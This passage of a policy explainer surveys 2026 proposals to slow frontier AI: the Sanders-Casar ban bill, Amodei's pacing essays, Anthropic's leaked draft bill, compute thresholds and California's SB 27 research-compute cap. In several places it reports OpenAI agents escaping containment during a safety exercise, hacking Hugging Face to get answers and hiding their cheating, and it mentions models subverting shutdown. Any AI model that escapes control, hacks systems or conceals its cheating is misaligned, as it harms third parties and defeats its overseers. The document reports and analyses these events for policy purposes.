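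Wilkins reports that the department's secretary could redefine "advanced" AI and adjust the 10^25 threshold as technology changes. Under S.2938, an earlier bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal in 2025, the Secretary of Energy could propose another definition in place of 10^26 operations, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation.

Letting one official change the threshold would allow it to keep up with improvements in training methods. If methods improved tenfold a year, as Ho guessed, and the department took two years to open, a run just under 10^25 FLOP would by then produce a model as capable as one from a 10^27 FLOP run today, which is slightly larger than the run behind GPT-6 Astra. But a secretary could also raise the threshold to 10^28 and exempt every company in the country, or lower it until the pause covered a business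 that had offended the president. Zvi had raised a similar worry about the discretion that the Center for AI Policy's model bill gave officials.

### Can a capability rule work before training?

The three rules partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The pause would not apply to a company that trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, twice the total for DeepSeek-R1. If tests then showed that the model could do most of an AI researcher's job, the precursor ban would apply, but a law based only on size would not cover the model. The pause would also stop a company from starting a run of 10^26 operations when it may have no idea which traits will emerge.

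The first company, though, already possesses a banned system on the day it discovers the trait. Sanders and Casar expected this to some extent, since their summary has the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Supervised destruction is a reasonable answer for a model that can help with weapons and is still under the company's control, but a poor one for a superintelligence that would resist being destroyed. Limits on training size were originally meant to prevent that situation.

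California's legislators dropped a clause in SB 1047 that relied on developers to certify a model's capabilities before training, but under the Act, developers could face prison over a similar judgement. Its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. In criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer who was genuinely surprised by a model's capabilities might not have committed a crime. The capability ban would still have some force before training, because a company whose last model nearly automated research, and which expects the next to be better, would be taking a known risk by training it.

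The more damaging objection is that current models already have the listed traits. Reason quotes the sponsors' press release, which says today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident that Sanders cited in his announcement. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. Those agents could both hack and deceive, in the ordinary sense of the words.

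The words also leave room for dispute. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. "Automate" is less open to dispute because it has no such qualifier, but it is still unclear how much of the work a model must do alone.

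Read literally, the Act would make some of the most widely used AI products illegal to possess, as Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have done in 2023. Casar has said that the Act would not pause all AI systems, but its sponsors may want the leading models withdrawn. If they don't, the bill needs either an exemption for existing models, like the one in MIRI's draft, or a minimum level for each trait. Setting those levels would mean choosing tests and pass marks, and the difficulty of doing that is what led advocates to count FLOP. The FLOP threshold is still the only one of the Act's three rules that a company could be confident of following before it starts a training run.

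### Reactions in September

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

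Other people who worry about advanced AI did not fully support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had recently called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supported a new agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but opposed a permanent ban by one country alone. He wrote this on the day of the announcement, before the sponsors had released the full text, but the final version kept the permanent ban.

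The Act directs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and the sponsors' summary mentions export controls. But until other countries agreed, the ban would bind only the United States. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory domestic pause without such an agreement. He answered that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address what happens if a Chinese company does not pause.

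The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank in Washington, rejected any such ban. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Casar also talks about medical breakthroughs, so they disagree partly about whether such benefits require systems above the limit. Casar's case is supported by specialised biology models, which have mostly been far smaller than 10^25 FLOP. General models that do research would be evidence for Castro's view, and they would be banned under the first precursor trait.

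Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI at the UN General Assembly the day before the sponsors released their text. He described AI development as a race with China in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders and Casar want to prohibit the superintelligence that Trump presented as the goal of this race, though he was not responding to the Act.

### After the November elections

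In September the bill was unlikely to pass a Congress controlled by Republicans, who had struggled to agree even on modest AI rules. Democrats then won control of Congress in the November elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari called on the party to put a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda on its first day. Wilkins said the bill was gaining momentum but was unsure whether moderate Democrats would support it.

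The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if both chambers passed it, Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber, which would require many Republican votes. Sanders has found some allies on the right, including Bannon, who also opposes data centres, but such allies are more common outside Congress than in it.

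In early November, Casar posted "Ban RSI". RSI is short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the same. In an interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" against it should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, as Reason observed. A narrower bill would have to specify how much of a company's research its own models may do.

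## Autumn 2026: the dispute over 10^25 and caps on research computing

AI companies had been warning about recursive self-improvement for months when Casar called for a ban on it. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

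On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller laboratories, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later, the total had passed 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. The pause letter of 2023 had demanded an immediate halt when nobody had the means to verify one, whereas the employees wanted the means first and left open when to use them.

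OpenAI responded that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The company had said much the same about limiting the growth of compute in early 2023.

### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the letter and in September asked for a slowdown himself. His first reason, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he took as a warning. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but with no worse intentions, could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

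Amodei's plan had three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would help them, because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

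Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Belrose made a similar objection in 2023. Amodei thinks current models can teach safety researchers so much that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei (2026), in a second essay published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under his proposal, the government could block a model's release, and also its training or use inside the company, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary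 or secret decisions.

The speed limit would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models during a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei proposes a wait rather than a ban because self-improvement comes in degrees. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data, which he considers unremarkable. At the other extreme, he thinks full recursive self-improvement with no human involved would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

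He still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe safe development was possible.

### How much time a delay buys

Anthropic also took two steps on its own. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports the training delay.

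A six-week delay sounds like the bigger sacrifice, but it may achieve much less. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants a much stronger slowdown than Amodei does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the group's simulation to estimate how far each measure would push back two milestones. These are the median results:

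| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| One pre-training run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous abilities in general | – |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A company that postpones a training run keeps testing better methods in the meantime and uses them when the run starts, so it recovers most of the lost time. A waiting period, however, applies to each new model, and each time the company has to do its research with an older AI assistant.

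These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland calls the assumptions behind the last row generous. He assumed the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. But if the ranking of the measures is right, it counts against any policy that only delays or shrinks individual training runs.

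### Anthropic's draft bill

Between the two essays, people who normally agreed with Anthropic criticized its lobbying. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the conditions for a government block under the leaked bill. The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, involve either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to make its case to a federal court rather than act alone.

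Shakeel Hashim, editor of the publication Transformer, thought the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) noted that the court would decide without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

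The evaluators were another weak point. They could certify themselves, and the companies they examined could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Evaluators would have had to report any imminent risk they found within 72 hours, but companies could choose evaluators who were unlikely to find one.

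Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. That bill set standards and licensing requirements for evaluators. Both bills overrode state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, but Anthropic's would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, the Department of Commerce could never have set standards for what counts as safe. Hashim did credit Anthropic with better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

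Anthropic's draft set its threshold at 10^25, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's 10^26, so it covered more models. But it gave the government less power over each of them, so the thresholds are a poor guide to how strict the two bills were.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the criticism within days. In extracts quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into a bill, but did not include everything it wanted. He said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws. He defended a meaningful standard of proof in court to guard against abuse, but accepted that it must not be so high that nobody ever used the power. The damage thresholds came from California law, and he agreed that it was probably time to review them.

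Cimino had compared the emergency procedure to those for workplace accidents and chemical hazards, where courts can weigh harm against benefit. Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so officials should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He said officials had already done this to Claude Fable 5 in a damaging, improvised way, and that a formal procedure with a quick appeal would be better for everyone.

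Anthropic had reason to fear an arbitrary government, since the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use Claude. But by 30 November Amodei was asking for more than the draft contained. "Unacceptable" risk is a broader test than imminent risk, and his essay covers training and internal use.

In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals in Congress. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act was the least prescriptive and had no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would let a federal agency limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or limit the inputs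 used to develop them, which could include computing power. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### Is 10^25 still the frontier?

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the number in Anthropic's draft the day after the leak. In a post reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), he said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but argued that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

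Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei's second essay. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that the leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He warned that start-ups and independent developers would have to pay for safeguards meant for far more powerful systems, and that large companies could absorb such costs more easily.

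His arithmetic is right for the largest run, since Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 94 times the threshold. But Sam McCandlish's disclosure in December showed how unrepresentative that run is. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, their training compute was less than ten times the threshold that Sacks considered far too low.

McCandlish's figure is credible because it fits Epoch's estimates for most of the best models in the years after GPT-4, and because it is awkward for Anthropic to reveal. A threshold of 10^26 would spare most of the company's own models while covering its rivals' largest ones. The figure does not show that every powerful model is small, since it describes only "most" of Anthropic's models, and the biggest could exceed 10^26.

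Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude some of the most capable models on the market, and raising it to 10^27, Sacks's figure for the frontier, would exclude every model in Epoch's database.

Sacks's point about start-ups is stronger. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $10 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But even if the forecast of 165 models above that size by the end of 2028 is right, they would come from far fewer companies than most of Silicon Valley, since large companies train several each. The AI Act already imposes duties on any start-up that sells such a model in Europe, so an American law with similar duties would add less than Sacks implies. His complaint gets stronger over time, as computing becomes cheaper and smaller firms can afford runs of that size.

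Lawmakers can address that complaint without raising the threshold by adding a company-size test, such as the revenue test in California's SB 53. The compute threshold then only has to exclude large companies that train small models, so setting it somewhat too low does little harm.

### Limiting research instead of runs

Sacks and McCandlish were arguing about which models a law should cover. Another proposal that autumn would limit the share of a company's computing power that may go into making AI more capable, which would make the size of a model nearly irrelevant. That share would include the final training run, the experiments before it, producing training data and research done by AI agents.

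In November, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen explained in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) how outsiders could check such a limit. Both had worked with Lifland on AI 2027, a widely read forecast of how AI might escape control. In their example, a company without the limit puts 66 per cent of its computing into capabilities research. This includes 2 per cent that serves customers but also produces conversations the company later trains on. Another 19 per cent only serves customers, and 15 per cent goes to safeguards, other research and idle machines. Under the limit, capabilities research falls to 20 per cent and service to customers rises to 51 per cent.

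The company keeps its chips and can earn money with the ones it takes away from research. The limit therefore costs it less than a halt would, at least if it has enough customers to use the extra capacity.

Their scheme has four steps.

**Logging.** The company records every job its chips run, measured in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). For a research job, the log includes who started it and when, the type of chip, the code and data, and any further jobs or agents it launched. When a model answers questions, the log includes the account used, the number of tokens, and whether the answers will later be used in training. It also includes a transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids the company to keep one.

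The company converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. People and AI systems then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. A project that helps with both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit they can't draw this line precisely. They think the exact definition matters little as long as nothing on the permitted side can greatly advance capabilities. Chips that are broken, on standby or not yet in use go into a separate category.

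**Disclosure.** The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its conversion rates between chips and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of the projects it classed as harmless, for example 30 of them, drawn in proportion to the computing they used. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless computing really went to capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project with a probability of

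1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 per cent

If only 2 per cent did, the chance would fall to about 45 per cent. Someone would still have to recognise the project from its description.

**Verification.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong reason to cheat. Without lying outright, a company could do research on computers that the log does not cover, or label capabilities work as something else. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. If they mean 6 per cent of all computing, a company that reports using 20 per cent for research could be using 26, almost a third more than the law allows.

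They would first put the disclosures in each company's safety framework under SB 53, and then in its financial reports, where a false statement is riskier for executives. They expect this alone to make chief executives and boards check their own figures much more carefully.

A cap on research computing solves several problems with limits on single runs. Officials do not have to know how much computation a dangerous system requires. They also do not have to decide whether a model's total includes the computing used for its teacher model, synthetic data or reinforcement learning, because all of it counts against the same allowance.

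But the cap does not stop a large run. Under a 20 per cent cap, a company with a million H100 equivalents, about as many as OpenAI's site in Abilene, could use 200,000 of them for research. At 40 per cent utilisation, these could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in under five months if the company stopped all its other experiments. If a run of that size might itself produce an uncontrollable AI, the cap gives little protection.

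A percentage also loosens as the company grows:

research computing = permitted share × total computing

Cutting the share from 66 to 20 per cent reduces research computing by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total then grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds chip sales growing, research computing returns to its old level after about 16 months. The cap still slows the company, which would otherwise be doing far more research by then, but an authority that wanted to hold research constant would have to keep cutting the share. Because the company keeps its chips, it could more than triple its research computing almost immediately if the law lapsed. This compute overhang is much smaller than the 125-fold jump that could follow a three-year cap on training runs.

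Lifland prefers such caps to Amodei's proposed power to block models that become dangerous before their safeguards are ready. He thinks governments should have that power, because he doesn't trust companies to judge their own models in the public interest. But using it requires judging whether a particular model is safe, and he expects every decision to be contested while the science of risk assessment is so immature. An auditor checking a cap has the narrower task of measuring how a company divides its chips.

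### California's SB 27

The first bill to adopt this design appeared three weeks later. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December, the first day of California's new legislative session. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists the bill's sponsors as the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the advocacy groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project.

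Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, give the fullest account of the text. They support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it. Its limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", which means a company that meets both of these conditions:

- it has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP;
- it has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past twelve months, counting computing and staff.

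The second condition addresses Sacks's worry about start-ups. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets five laboratories.

From 1 April 2027, such a company could use no more than a set percentage of its computing for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now.

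A waiting period would start on the same day. Its length is also blank, and it is counted from the last change to a model's parameters. During the wait, the company may train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it, and run it for safety and security. It may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs and trains frontier models. Further training changes the parameters and restarts the wait, so under a 60-day wait, a company that updates its best model every month could never use the newest version for either purpose.

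Lifland and colleagues think the two limits suit different stages. The cap has a strong effect immediately because it removes computing that researchers use today. The wait matters more once AI systems do most of the research, since each generation would otherwise start building the next as soon as it was finished.

Starting in July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which prepares the state for disasters, could also slow AI progress in other ways or require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing on safety, and according to Focal News it would adjust the caps quarterly. Companies would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing, what their models can do, and how much their employees think AI speeds up their work. The state could fine a violator up to $1 million a day or an unspecified percentage of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater,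 but nobody could go to prison.

A companion bill, AB 1, would lower SB 53's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, put evaluators inside companies and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. SB 11, introduced the same day, would impose an outright moratorium, according to Zvi. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the package as including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

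### Support and objections

Supporters of SB 27 mainly argue that the matter is urgent. Zvi would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, and doesn't consider waiting for Congress a credible option. Lifland and colleagues hope, "quite optimistically", for a delay of a year or so, which could allow time for safety research and for negotiating federal and international limits. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind welcomed the bill, as did Nate Soares of MIRI.

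A well-known AI commentator who posts as Roon liked AB 1 but had mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its percentage cap. Zvi expected others to call the bills regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the leading companies from competition. That charge fits SB 27 poorly because its main limits fall only on the largest developers. A rival that spends less than $1 billion a year could put all its computing into research.

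The most detailed objections come from supporters of the bill. Lifland and colleagues worry most about the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which Sacks thought too low. The cap and the wait cover only models trained with more than that, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. The group thinks methods already improve so fast that a new model below the threshold can outperform the larger but older models allowed after a wait of several months.

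The estimates of algorithmic progress put some limits on this claim. If methods improve by a factor of r each year, a new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP matches one that is t years old and took M FLOP when

r^t = M / 10^25

At Ho's guess of tenfold a year, the small model matches a six-month-old model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or a year-old model of 10^26. At MIRI's highest figure, 60-fold, those ages fall to about three and seven months. All four ages are longer than the 60-to-90-day delay Amodei proposed, so under that delay a company would usually do better to wait for its larger model. The exemption becomes a loophole if the legislature chooses a longer delay, or if AI speeds up research beyond any past rate, as Lifland and colleagues expect. The loophole could do more damage to the research cap, because researchers test many ideas on small models first. Lifland and colleagues recommend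 removing or revising the exemption.

The 10^25 line also affects which companies are covered, because only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion. A company that shifted enough of its research to smaller models might escape the cap altogether. A covered company could also leave research to start-ups, which may use its newest models immediately and without using up its allowance. Lifland and colleagues fear that the results would then reach the covered company.

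The bill requires independent verification of the monthly reports only from October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator could not audit companies itself before then. Each company could choose its own method of counting operations, and one with many types of chip could assign them to make its research share look small. Dean and Larsen's four steps would partly address these problems, but they say this would require the stronger auditing.

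SB 27 also does not restrict developers elsewhere. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore sees domestic limits as a way to gain time for an agreement with China and to show that the United States is serious. Amodei considers such an agreement less important, and Lifland reads him as believing that the right choices at home could be nearly enough.

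Congress might also override the state. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. The three newer federal proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

The bill may still come too late for its strongest supporters. One of Lifland's co-workers thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will match the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the limits are due to start. White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's session begins in earnest on 4 January. That leaves legislators less than three months to fill in the bill's percentage and waiting period and pass it.
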